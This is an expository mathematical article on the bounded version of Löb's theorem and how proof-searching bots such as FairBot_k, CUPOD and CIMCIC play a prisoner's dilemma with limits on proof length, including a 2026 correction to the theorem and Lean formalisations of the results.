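For every sentence φ and fixed k, PA proves □_k φ → φ, because it can check all texts of at most k symbols. If one of them proves φ, then PA proves φ. If none does, PA proves ¬□_k φ. The implication follows in both cases. For example, PA proves that no proof of ⊥ has at most a million symbols, so it proves □_k ⊥ → ⊥ for k = 1,000,000. If PA is consistent, though, it does not prove ⊥.

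FairBot's code gives something stronger than a separate check for each k. Let p(k) be the sentence "FairBot_k(FairBot_k) = C". From the code, PA can prove in a single argument that

for all k, □_k p(k) → p(k).

The bounded theorem starts from a statement of this kind, which covers every budget at once.

The length limit can also block a step in the proof of Löb's theorem, the one from □ψ to □□ψ. This step normally works because anyone who has a proof can verify it, but a written verification of a k-symbol proof may take more than k symbols and so exceed the limit. Critch solves this by letting ψ refer only to proofs much shorter than the limit, which leaves room to verify them.

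### What the bounded theorem assumes

Critch measures proofs in symbols, since a three-line proof may contain a line too long for any computer to store. His theorem covers any first-order proof system S, such as an extension of PA, that

- can represent every computable function,
- can write a number k in about lg k symbols, where lg is the logarithm to base 2, and
- lets a proof define abbreviations and use them later.

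In the usual notation of PA, the number 5 is SSSSS0, with one S for each unit, so a length limit of a billion would take a billion symbols to write, compared with 30 in binary. With abbreviations, a proof needs to contain a long number or formula in full only once.

The proof also uses the following facts about lengths, where c stands for a constant that can change from one use to the next:

- **Joining.** A proof of φ → χ with a symbols and a proof of φ with b symbols give a proof of χ with at most a + b + c symbols.
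- **Filling in a number.** If S proves φ(k) for all k in one general proof, then for each particular k there is a proof of φ(k) with at most c·lg k symbols (for k above 1).
- **Checking.** If φ has a proof of at most n symbols, then S can prove that fact in at most E(n) symbols.

S must be able to prove these facts itself. They replace the three facts about □ used in the unlimited proof. Critch calls E the *proof expansion function*. He expects it to be roughly proportional to n in a well-designed system, because checking a line only requires comparing strings if the line records which earlier lines it uses. The theorem also allows E to grow faster.

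In the 2016 statement of the bounded Löb theorem, p(k) is a formula about a number k, and f is a computable function that, for every c, eventually exceeds every constant multiple of E(c·lg k). If S proves "for all k, □_f(k) p(k) → p(k)", then there is a number k̂ such that S proves "for all k > k̂, p(k)".

The growth condition is easy to meet. If E(n) is proportional to n, f(k) = (lg k)² grows fast enough. FairBot_k's proof-length limit, f(k) = k, grows much faster, and would be enough even if checking an n-symbol proof took n¹⁰ symbols.

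### The proof, with lengths

The proof uses two length limits smaller than f, called g and h. The function g must eventually outgrow lg k, h must outgrow E(g), and f must outgrow h. If f(k) = k and E(n) is proportional to n, we can choose g to be the cube root of k and h to be g². For k = 10^12, g is 10^4, h is 10^8, and lg k is only about 40.

A version of the diagonal lemma provides a formula ψ(k) for which S proves, for all k,

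ψ(k) ↔ (□_g ψ(k) → p(k))

Each ψ(k) is therefore a statement about its own short proofs. In the table, ψ, p, f, g and h all depend on k, and the line numbers match those in the proof for the case with no length limit.

| Line | S proves, for all large k | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ψ → (□_g ψ → p) | choice of ψ |
| 2 | □_a (ψ → (□_g ψ → p)) | line 1 with k filled in, where a = c·lg k |
| 3 | □_g ψ → □_b (□_g ψ → p) | line 2, joining, where b = a + g + c |
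| 4 | □_b (□_g ψ → p) → (□_h □_g ψ → □_d p) | joining, where d = b + h + c |
| 5 | □_g ψ → □_h □_g ψ | checking, since E(g) < h |
| 6 | □_g ψ → □_f p | lines 3, 4 and 5, since d < f |
| 7 | □_f p → p | the assumption |
| 8 | □_g ψ → p | lines 6 and 7 |
| 9 | ψ | line 8, choice of ψ |
| 10 | □_g ψ | line 9 with k filled in, since c·lg k < g |
| 11 | p | lines 8 and 10 |

Lines 1 to 6 build a proof of p from a short proof of ψ and a verification of that proof. Most of the length comes from the verification, which may take up to h symbols. In the example with k = 10^12, the proof of p has about a hundred million symbols, a tiny fraction of the limit.

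Line 10 shows why the theorem has to cover all budgets at once. Lines 1 to 9 form a single proof about every large k, so its length does not depend on k. Filling in the digits of a particular k gives a proof of ψ(k) that fits within g. If each budget needed its own proof of ψ(k), the proofs might grow too fast with k to fit.

For FairBot_k, p(k) is "FairBot_k(FairBot_k) = C" and f(k) = k, so the theorem shows that two copies cooperate for every k above some k̂. They can find a proof well within their length limit, because substituting k into the general proof from line 11 takes only a constant multiple of lg k symbols. Doubling k therefore adds only a constant number of symbols.

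### Bots with different budgets

Suppose FairBot_n can use proofs of at most a million symbols, and FairBot_m's limit, m, is a number with ten million digits. FairBot_m's code contains m, so any statement about FairBot_m is too long to fit in FairBot_n's proofs, and FairBot_n defects.

Critch avoids this by raising each agent's limit on proof length when its opponent's code is longer. Let G be an increasing function. An agent A_k is *G-fair* if S proves that A_k cooperates whenever there is a proof of at most k + G(ℓ) symbols that its opponent cooperates with it, where ℓ is the length of the opponent's code. FairBot_k with this higher limit is G-fair, but agents with different code can be G-fair too.

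**Cooperation theorem.** Suppose k eventually outgrows E(c·lg k) for every constant c. Let f be a function that grows faster than all of these but slower than k, and suppose G(ℓ) > 6f(2^ℓ) for every ℓ. Then for any G-fair agents A_k and B_k, there is a threshold r such that A_m and B_n cooperate with each other whenever m and n both exceed r.

The 2^ℓ appears because a program with budget k has to contain the number k, so its length ℓ is at least about lg k. If E is proportional to n, f(k) = (lg k)² works, and an extra budget of G(ℓ) = 7ℓ², which grows with the square of the opponent's length, is then large enough.

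For the proof, let p(k) be the statement that A_m and B_n cooperate with each other for all m and n above k. Suppose p(k) has a proof of at most f(k) symbols. Filling in particular values of m and n gives a proof that A_m cooperates with B_n. Its length is at most

4f(k) + 2 lg m + lg n + c

When B_n plays A_m, it can search proofs of more than n + 6f(m) symbols. For large m and n, the n term covers lg n + c, and the 6f(m) term covers the rest because m > k. B_n therefore finds the proof and cooperates, and A_m cooperates for the same reason. So for large k, S proves that if p(k) has a proof of at most f(k) symbols, then p(k) is true. The bounded Löb theorem then gives p(k) for all k above some threshold.

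Since these agents halt, one can imagine running them on separate computers that print their moves at the same moment. Each finds its proof before the other prints anything, but FairBot_n still could not gain by printing D at the last moment. Critch explains that no program can defect while FairBot_m cooperates, because FairBot_m cooperates only with programs that provably cooperate. A program that prints D at the last moment defects, so FairBot_m would have found no proof that it cooperates.

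### The gap found in 2026

In July 2026, Levine used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to audit a list of open problems in mathematics for AI safety. While checking a problem about proof lengths in Löb's theorem, the model found a gap in the published proof of Critch's bounded theorem and proposed a repair. Critch corrected the theorem's hypothesis in a post on X on July 28.

Levine does not name the step that failed or quote the corrected hypothesis. But in his open problem, he asks solvers to establish, for a specific system, the "internal domination" that the theorem requires. One function dominates another if it eventually stays above it, and "internal" means that S can prove this. This suggests that the problem lies in lines 5, 6 and 10, which rely on inequalities such as d < f(k). The 2016 theorem assumes only that f grows fast enough, but the proof requires that S can prove it does.

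A counterexample shows that the difference matters. Let p(k) be the sentence "S has no proof of a contradiction with at most k symbols", and define

- f(k) = k if p(k) is true, and
- f(k) = 0 if p(k) is false.

A computer can calculate f(k) by checking finitely many texts. If S is consistent, p(k) is true for every k, so f(k) = k and f grows fast enough.

S can also prove that □_f(k) p(k) → p(k) for all k. If p(k) is true, so is the implication. If p(k) is false, then f(k) = 0, and since no proof has zero symbols, □_f(k) p(k) is false and the implication still holds. So f and p meet all the hypotheses of the 2016 theorem, which would then imply that S proves p(k) for all k above some k̂. That would amount to S proving its own consistency, which Gödel's second theorem rules out if S is consistent.

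The proof fails at line 6. The inequality d < f(k) holds for all large k, but S cannot prove this because it cannot rule out that f drops to 0. The theorem is therefore false if any program that computes f may be used to describe it in S. Kreisel's answer to Henkin's question relied on the similar fact that a proof search can give only correct answers even when PA cannot prove that it does.

The natural repair is to assume that S proves the growth inequalities. This is a small change for FairBot_k, because its budget is k and PA can easily prove that k eventually exceeds any fixed power of lg k. The argument also needs a specific bound on E that S can prove. Critch's estimate that E is roughly proportional to proof length does not provide one, so the result had to be worked out for a particular proof system.

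Levine, citing the 2026 workshop paper *Proving Your Way to Cooperation*, reports a Lean proof of a version of the theorem for a purpose-built proof calculus. A result for such a calculus does not automatically apply to PA.

Later work by Duclaux and colleagues does cover PA, extended with two constants for the moves C and D and an axiom that one of them is 0 and the other is 1. This adds no new theorems about numbers, since every model of PA can interpret the constants this way. They measure proof length in symbols. They state a bounded Löb theorem for this system and derive that two copies of FairBot_k, which they call DupocBot, cooperate for all sufficiently large k. Lean has checked their results without any project-specific assumptions, so the cooperation result no longer depends on Critch's estimates.

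### Could the threshold be an infinite number?

Another objection comes from Stevens (2016), who accepts in *Parametric Bounded Version of Löb's Theorem* that the bounded theorem may be true but doubts that it applies to programs anyone could run. His objection concerns *non-standard models* of PA, which are structures that satisfy all its axioms but contain extra numbers, each larger than every ordinary number.

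Stevens points out that an agent reasoning in first-order logic cannot tell whether it is working in such a model. If k̂ were one of the extra numbers, the theorem would guarantee cooperation only for budgets that are infinite from our point of view. The model would also contain "proofs" with infinitely many steps, which would count as proofs like any others.

The objection fails against the theorem as Critch states it. Stevens translates the whole theorem into the model, including the claim that k̂ exists, but Critch makes that claim outside S. The claim is that there is an ordinary number k̂ for which S proves a particular sentence containing the digits of k̂. The proof is a finite text, like any proof in S, so k̂ is finite too. Because S proves the sentence, it holds in every model of S, including the ordinary numbers if S is sound.

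The programs do not work inside a model either. FairBot_k examines actual texts of at most k symbols, and none of them is infinite.

Stevens's worry would apply to a weaker theorem in which S proved only that *some* k̂ exists, because a consistent but unsound theory can prove that a number with a certain property exists even though no ordinary number has that property. If S is sound, even the weaker theorem would guarantee an ordinary k̂.

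Non-standard numbers help explain the counterexample to the 2016 theorem. If S is a consistent extension of PA, some models of S contain a non-standard "proof" of a contradiction. In such a model, f(k) = k for every ordinary k, but f drops to 0 once k reaches the length of that proof, so S cannot prove that f keeps growing.

### FairBot_k against DefectBot

Duclaux and colleagues show that FairBot_k and DefectBot defect against each other for every k, as the unlimited FairBot and DefectBot do.

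PA cannot prove the unlimited FairBot's defection. For each particular k, it can prove FairBot_k's defection by tracing the whole search, but the number of texts to search grows exponentially with k. With an alphabet of 100 symbols and a length limit of 1,000, there are more than 10^2000 texts.

A much shorter way uses Con(n), the sentence "PA has no proof of a contradiction with at most n symbols". PA can easily refute the claim that DefectBot cooperates. If FairBot_k found a proof of that claim, joining it to the refutation would give a proof of a contradiction only slightly longer than k. Conversely, a proof of a contradiction slightly shorter than k would give FairBot_k a proof that DefectBot cooperates. So proving that FairBot_k defects against DefectBot is about as hard as proving Con(n) for n close to k.

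Harvey Friedman and Pavel Pudlák studied how long such proofs must be. *On Formally Undecidable Propositions of Nondeterministic Complexity and Related Classes* (2026) gives both bounds:

- PA has a proof of Con(n) whose length is at most a polynomial in n.
- For some ε > 0, every PA proof of Con(n) has at least n^ε symbols when n is large.

The upper bound uses a *partial truth predicate*. PA cannot define truth for all its formulas, but it can do so for formulas up to a given length. It can then prove that the axioms up to that length are true and that the rules of proof preserve truth. So every line of a proof with at most n symbols is true, and none can be a contradiction. This argument covers all the texts at once.

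The lower bound uses the same kind of sentence as the earlier googolplex example. For a number m, let δ be the sentence "δ has no PA proof of at most m symbols". If δ had such a proof, PA could verify it in about E(m) symbols, which would refute δ. The proof and the refutation together would prove a contradiction in about m + E(m) symbols. So if n is slightly larger than m + E(m), PA can derive δ from Con(n) in a few more symbols.

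If PA is consistent, δ has no proof of m symbols or fewer, so a proof of Con(n) cannot be much shorter than m. For example, if E(m) grows like m³, then m is about n^(1/3), and the proof needs at least roughly that many symbols.

Gödel's second theorem follows from the lower bound. If PA proved its own consistency, it would prove Con(n) for all n in one general proof. Filling in a particular n would take only about lg n more symbols, so for large n the whole proof would be shorter than the lower bound of n^ε.

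PA+1 does have such short proofs of both Con(n) and sentences like δ. For each n, *Adversarial Problems and the Limits of Uniform Resolution* (2025) constructs a sentence that has no proof of n symbols or fewer in a given consistent theory, but has a proof of about lg n symbols once the theory's consistency is added as an axiom.

For FairBot_k's defection against DefectBot, the lengths compare as follows:

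| Way of proving the defection | Theory | Length of the proof |
|---|---|---|
| Trace the whole search | PA | exponential in k |
| Use a partial truth predicate | PA | at most polynomial in k |
| Any method | PA | at least about k^ε |
| Use the axiom that PA is consistent | PA+1 | about lg k |

Mutual cooperation between two copies of FairBot_k, by contrast, has PA proofs whose length grows only with lg k.

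The bounds do not settle whether PA can prove FairBot_k's defection in k symbols or fewer. This matters when another program with the same limit on proof length has to predict the defection. The underlying question is whether Con(n) has a proof of about n symbols. Duclaux and colleagues call this the *bounded consistency problem* and know of no answer.

### How large does k have to be?

The theorems show that two copies of FairBot_k cooperate for every k above some threshold k̂, but they do not give an explicit value for k̂, and Levine lists finding one as an open problem. Solving it would require choosing a specific proof system and coding, then working out every constant in the proof.

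A careful choice of g can greatly reduce the proven threshold, as some invented figures show. Suppose that lines 1 to 9 of the proof take 10,000 symbols, and that checking a proof takes 100 times its length. Line 10 then requires g to be slightly more than 10,000. If g is the cube root of k, the budget must exceed 10^12. If g is instead k/102, checking a proof of length g takes 100k/102 symbols, which leaves just enough room for the other steps, and a budget of slightly more than a million is enough.

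The proven threshold may also be far above the smallest budget at which cooperation occurs. Two copies defect if k is too small for a proof to contain the sentence they are trying to prove. For larger k below k̂, the theorem does not determine what they do. Cooperation at one budget does not obviously imply cooperation at the next, because FairBot_k and FairBot_(k+1) are different programs that look for proofs of different sentences.

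Running the bots would settle individual cases, but the number of texts makes this impractical for any realistic budget. Levine suggests starting with a weaker proof system and two explicitly written agents and tabulating the smallest k at which they cooperate.

Levine also asks a more general question about the unlimited Löb theorem. If a system has a k-symbol proof of □P → P, how long might the shortest proof of P be? In the standard argument, most of the extra length seems to come from line 10, where the system has to verify the whole proof so far, including the k-symbol proof of □P → P. This takes roughly E(k) symbols, plus an amount that depends on the length of P. He asks for a polynomial bound with explicit constants for one standard system.

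For FairBot-like agents, he asks whether the threshold for cooperation grows only polynomially with the length of the agents' descriptions.

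## Pairings under a length limit, and what machines have checked

With unlimited search, FairBot defects against AntiFairBot and AntiFairBot cooperates, whichever levels of the ladder they search. A limit on proof length can change FairBot's move, and raising that limit can lower FairBot's score.

### FairBot against AntiFairBot with budgets

FairBot_m has budget m and AntiFairBot_n has budget n, and both search for proofs in PA. As before, let p be "FairBot_m cooperates with AntiFairBot_n" and q be "AntiFairBot_n cooperates with FairBot_m". The two source codes give

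p ↔ □_m q and q ↔ ¬□_n p

If PA is sound, AntiFairBot_n cooperates with FairBot_m for all budgets m and n. Suppose AntiFairBot_n defected. Then it found a proof of p, the statement that FairBot_m cooperates, so FairBot_m does cooperate. But FairBot_m cooperates only if it finds a proof of q, the statement that AntiFairBot_n cooperates, so q is true, a contradiction.

That leaves (D, C) and (C, C). The outcome is (C, C) if q has a proof of at most m symbols, and (D, C) otherwise.

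Suppose first that AntiFairBot has a much larger budget than FairBot. If FairBot_m found a proof of q, PA could verify that proof in about E(m) symbols, where E is the proof expansion function from Critch's theorem. A few more symbols would give p, because FairBot_m acts on the proof. If n is large enough to cover this proof of p, AntiFairBot_n finds it and defects, so q is false even though PA proved it. If PA is sound, it therefore has no proof of q within FairBot's budget, and the outcome is (D, C). Duclaux and colleagues proved that E is at most a polynomial of degree 16 in their system, so in that system n needs to be only polynomially larger than m.

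Now suppose that FairBot has a much larger budget. AntiFairBot_n examines finitely many texts, and none of them is a proof of p. PA can prove q by showing one by one that each text fails. This proof is exponentially long in n, but if it fits within m, FairBot_m finds it and cooperates, and the outcome is (C, C). PA also proves p in this case, but every proof of p is too long for AntiFairBot_n to find.

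A FairBot with such a large budget can use an easier proof. If m is at least 2^n, its binary form has more than n digits. The sentence p contains FairBot_m's code, which contains m, so p is longer than n symbols and no proof of it can fit within n. This can be proved in PA by counting the symbols in p.

A programmer can get the same effect with a smaller budget by adding a comment of n symbols to FairBot's code. AntiFairBot_n then cannot prove anything about FairBot, and FairBot needs only enough symbols to prove how long its own code is. So the outcome depends on how the programs are written as well as on their budgets.

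| Budgets | Outcome | FairBot's payoff | AntiFairBot's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| n is large enough to verify any proof FairBot_m can find | (D, C) | 5 | 0 |
| m is large enough to trace AntiFairBot_n's whole search | (C, C) | 3 | 3 |
| Anything in between | (D, C) or (C, C) | 5 or 3 | 0 or 3 |

FairBot gets 5 when its search fails and only 3 when it succeeds, so it scores higher in this game with a small search budget.

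The last row includes equal budgets. Suppose both bots have budget k and FairBot_k finds a proof of q. If PA had a proof of a contradiction slightly shorter than k, AntiFairBot_k would find a proof of p and defect. So q implies that PA has no such proof. FairBot_k's proof of q can therefore be extended to a proof of Con(j), for some j slightly below k, and the extended proof is only slightly longer than k. Whether PA has such short proofs of Con(j) is the bounded consistency problem, which is open. Proving that equal budgets lead to (C, C) for all large k would solve it. If PA has no such short proofs, the outcome is (D, C).

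Giving an unlimited FairBot stronger axioms doesn't have the same effect, because an unlimited AntiFairBot would find PA's verification of any proof that FairBot acted on. Under a length limit, that verification can be too long for AntiFairBot to find.

### Bots that reason about their own cooperation

A length limit can also change the outcome against DefectBot. CUPOD, the version of MirrorBot with a length limit, cooperates unless it proves that its opponent defects. Critch and colleagues point out that with a limit of 10 symbols, CUPOD can't prove that DefectBot defects, so the outcome is (C, D). With a limit of a billion symbols, or about 200,000 pages, it finds a proof and the outcome is (D, D).

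FairBot_k and CUPOD both try to predict the opponent's move directly. Critch and colleagues also define CIMCIC ("Cooperate If My Cooperation Implies Cooperation") and DIMCID ("Defect If My Cooperation Implies Defection"), which check what their own cooperation would imply about that move.

| Bot | Looks for a proof that | Move with a proof | Move without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot_k | the opponent cooperates | C | D |
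| CUPOD | the opponent defects | D | C |
| CIMCIC | if CIMCIC cooperates, so does the opponent | C | D |
| DIMCID | if DIMCID cooperates, the opponent defects | D | C |

From here on, all four have the same budget k. Like FairBot_k, CIMCIC is unexploitable if its proof system is sound. When CIMCIC cooperates, it has proved that its cooperation implies the opponent's, so the opponent cooperates too.

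Two CIMCICs might seem stuck, each willing to cooperate only if the other will. But a short proof that both cooperate would also prove, in a few more lines, that either one's cooperation implies the other's. Both would then cooperate, so the bounded Löb theorem applies. Critch and colleagues proved six outcomes in this way, all for sufficiently large k:

| Pairing | Outcome |
|---|---|
| FairBot_k and FairBot_k | (C, C) |
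| CIMCIC and CIMCIC | (C, C) |
| FairBot_k and CIMCIC | (C, C) |
| CUPOD and CUPOD | (D, D) |
| DIMCID and DIMCID | (D, D) |
| CUPOD and DIMCID | (D, D) |

Without a length limit, CIMCIC is equivalent to FairBot. Let A mean that CIMCIC cooperates and B that its opponent does, so that A ↔ □(A → B). If □B holds, then so does □(A → B), and therefore A. Conversely, if A holds, then so does □(A → B), and by fact 3 so does □A, which together give □B. So A ↔ □B, which is FairBot's rule. With a length limit, the symbols used in these steps count toward the limit, so the two bots may behave differently when a proof barely fits.

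Critch and colleagues extended the result to a FairBot that makes random choices. It cooperates with probability q if it finds a proof that its opponent cooperates with probability at least q. If q is at least 0.5 and the budget is large, two copies both cooperate with probability at least 2q − 1, which is 80% when q = 0.9.

### Three pairings left open in 2022

The bounded Löb theorem helps when a short proof of an outcome would cause that outcome. Critch and colleagues found no such outcome for three of the pairings and thought new techniques might be needed.

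| Pairing | Critch and colleagues | With unlimited search | Duclaux and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot_k and CUPOD | conjectured (D, C) | (D, C) | (D, C) for every k |
| FairBot_k and DIMCID | open | (D, D) | (D, D) for large k |
| CUPOD and CIMCIC | open, but not (D, C) | (C, D) | (C, C), (D, D) or (C, D) |

The height procedure gives the results in the third column.

A symmetry argument suggests that FairBot_k and CUPOD play (D, C), but Critch and colleagues found a gap in it. Exchanging C and D in the code of one bot gives the code of the other, so the two should make opposite moves. FairBot_k never cooperates with a defector, which leaves only (D, C). However, both bots use the same proof checker, and it does not exchange the two letters. If C is coded as 1 and D as 0, for example, a proof about cooperation may be shorter than the corresponding proof about defection, and only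 one of the two might fit within k.

Duclaux and colleagues fixed this problem by choosing a proof system that treats the moves alike. Their added axiom about the constants for C and D doesn't specify which is 0 and which is 1, so swapping the constants throughout a proof gives another valid proof of the same length.

A program's code number stays the same when the constants are exchanged, so Duclaux and colleagues build the programs' names from the constants instead. The exchange then turns FairBot_k's name into CUPOD's. As a result, FairBot_k's search succeeds exactly when CUPOD's does, and the two make opposite moves. This proves the conjecture for this system at every budget. In a less symmetric system, (C, C) or (D, D) would require one bot to prove, within k symbols, that the other's search of the same length fails.

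The answer for DIMCID came from correcting a mistake by Critch and colleagues, who had given its game against CooperateBot as an easy exercise with the answer (C, C). A proof that DIMCID defects would be enough to prove "if I cooperate, my opponent defects", even though CooperateBot never defects, because an implication is true whenever its "if" part is false.

Let p be "DIMCID defects". Adding a few symbols to a proof of p gives a proof of the implication that DIMCID searches for. DIMCID would find that proof and defect, so p is true if it has a proof. By the bounded Löb theorem, p is therefore provable for large k, whatever the opponent does. DIMCID then always defects, as DefectBot does, and FairBot_k defects against it.

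CIMCIC doesn't have this problem. A proof that CIMCIC defects would also make its implication true, and CIMCIC would then cooperate. A sound system therefore contains no such proof within CIMCIC's budget.

CUPOD against CIMCIC remains open. Duclaux and colleagues reduce it to two questions about proof length:

1. Can CIMCIC prove within k symbols that its cooperation implies CUPOD's? If so, the outcome is (C, C).
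2. If not, can CUPOD prove within k symbols that CIMCIC defects? If so, the outcome is (D, D).

If both answers are no, the outcome is (C, D), as with unlimited search. A yes to either question for all large k would also solve the bounded consistency problem.

### PrudentBot with a budget

Critch and colleagues also asked whether PrudentBot has a version with limited search. Duclaux and colleagues define one that runs both of PrudentBot's tests with a budget of k symbols.

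Whether this bot is useful depends on the bounded consistency problem. FairBot_k defects against DefectBot because its proof search fails, and PrudentBot has to prove within the same budget that this search fails. If it can, it cooperates with FairBot_k, CIMCIC and itself. Otherwise, it defects against all 14 opponents that Duclaux and colleagues tested, including itself, and so resembles WeakPrudentBot, which runs both tests in PA.

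The unlimited PrudentBot avoids this by running its DefectBot test in PA+1. Duclaux and colleagues remark that bots with a limit on proof length can't move to a stronger system and can only raise the limit. PA can prove that FairBot_k defects against DefectBot with a proof whose length is polynomial in k, so a higher limit for the DefectBot test would let PrudentBot find the proof. But that might not be enough for cooperation, because FairBot_k would have to prove within k symbols that PrudentBot's longer search succeeds.

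### The Lean libraries

By 2026, researchers had begun to check results like these in the proof assistant Lean 4. According to Duclaux and colleagues, A. M. Berns's ModalAgents library covers the modal agents of Barasz and colleagues, whose proof search is unlimited.

*Proving Your Way to Cooperation*, which Duclaux's group presented at a workshop of the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, gave the first Lean formalisation with limits on proof length. It covers nine programs, which form 45 pairs, counting each program against itself. The researchers wrote proofs of all 45 outcomes by hand, and Lean checked them. They then built an automated pipeline that turns a plain-language description of a strategy into outcome theorems verified by Lean. The pipeline re-proved 40 of the 45 outcomes on its own.

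The group's later library covers twelve bots and settles 69 of their 78 pairings. For each of the other nine, Lean has checked which outcome follows from each answer to a question about proof length. A positive answer for any of these nine pairings would solve the bounded consistency problem.

All nine unsettled pairings involve FairBot_k or CIMCIC. One of them is FairBot_k against DBot, which runs its opponent's code against DefectBot and makes the opposite move. FairBot_k defects against DefectBot, so DBot cooperates with FairBot_k. But FairBot_k can prove this only by proving that it defects against DefectBot. If the proof fits within k symbols, the outcome is (C, C); otherwise, it is (D, C).

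Another is FairBot_k against a bot that defects only if it finds a proof that its opponent's text is exactly CUPOD's. FairBot_k's text is plainly different, so this bot cooperates. But to prove that it cooperates, FairBot_k has to prove that the bot's search finds no proof of a false statement, which again requires a proof of consistency up to a length of about k.

The later library has about 159,000 lines and took roughly two months. The researchers designed the definitions and the statements to be proved, while AI agents based on Anthropic's Claude models wrote most of the Lean code. About 96,000 of the lines prove that the proof system can verify its own proofs using polynomially many symbols, and that it can prove this about itself. This is the version of fact 3 that the bounded Löb theorem needs. Before the group proved it, they had to assume it in their theorem that two copies of FairBot_k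 cooperate.

Lean checks every step of a proof, so it doesn't matter whether a person or an AI wrote it. However, Lean can't check whether "proof length" or "program" has been defined as intended. Duclaux and colleagues list ten definitions that readers need to check themselves. Readers also need to trust the existing logic library that the work builds on.

Lean checks proofs about what the bots' searches would find, but doesn't run the searches. Critch and colleagues note that the bots could be much faster if they tried likely proofs first. The order of the search doesn't affect the outcome, but two copies of FairBot_k would cooperate almost immediately if the first text they examined were the proof of their cooperation.

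### Which programs to submit

Once the outcomes are known, choosing a program becomes an ordinary game with a payoff table. *Proving Your Way to Cooperation* reports a broad range of cooperative equilibria for its nine programs. Duclaux and colleagues give a full count for eight programs from the later library: CooperateBot, DefectBot, FairBot_k, CUPOD, DBot and three others that run their opponent's code against simple bots. One of these, TitForTatBot, copies the move its opponent makes against CooperateBot.

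The payoffs are 2 each for mutual cooperation, 0 each for mutual defection, 3 for exploiting the other player and −1 for being exploited. Two of the 36 pairings, FairBot_k against DBot and FairBot_k against a similar program, are unsettled. The main analysis assumes that FairBot_k fails to find the proof it needs in both.

A player may choose a program at random, so there are infinitely many equilibria. They can all be built by mixing 21 *extreme equilibria*, which fall into three groups:

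| Extreme equilibria | Probability of mutual cooperation | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 11/18 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 |

In every fully cooperative equilibrium, both players submit FairBot_k with probability at least 1/9. No other program appears in all of these equilibria. FairBot_k is useful because it lowers the payoff from defecting. Suppose one player submits CooperateBot with probability 2/3 and FairBot_k with probability 1/3. If the other player submits DefectBot, it gets 3 against CooperateBot and 0 against FairBot_k, for an average of 2, which is no better than cooperating. If the probability of FairBot_k were lower, DefectBot would do better than the cooperators.

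Duclaux and colleagues also simulated populations in which a program becomes more common when it scores above average. All 1,000 randomly chosen starting populations reached full cooperation. In 955 of them, FairBot_k, CooperateBot and TitForTatBot survived together, and in 8 only FairBot_k remained.

The result changes slightly under other assumptions. If FairBot_k does find the two doubtful proofs, 959 of the 1,000 populations reach full cooperation, and the other 41 are still defecting at the end of the simulation. Adding two programs, one that defects only against FairBot_k and one that defects only against CUPOD, reduces the share that reach full cooperation to 97.5%.

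The simulations leave out random changes in the population, so they don't test the earlier objection that CooperateBots could become common by chance among FairBots and let DefectBots spread.
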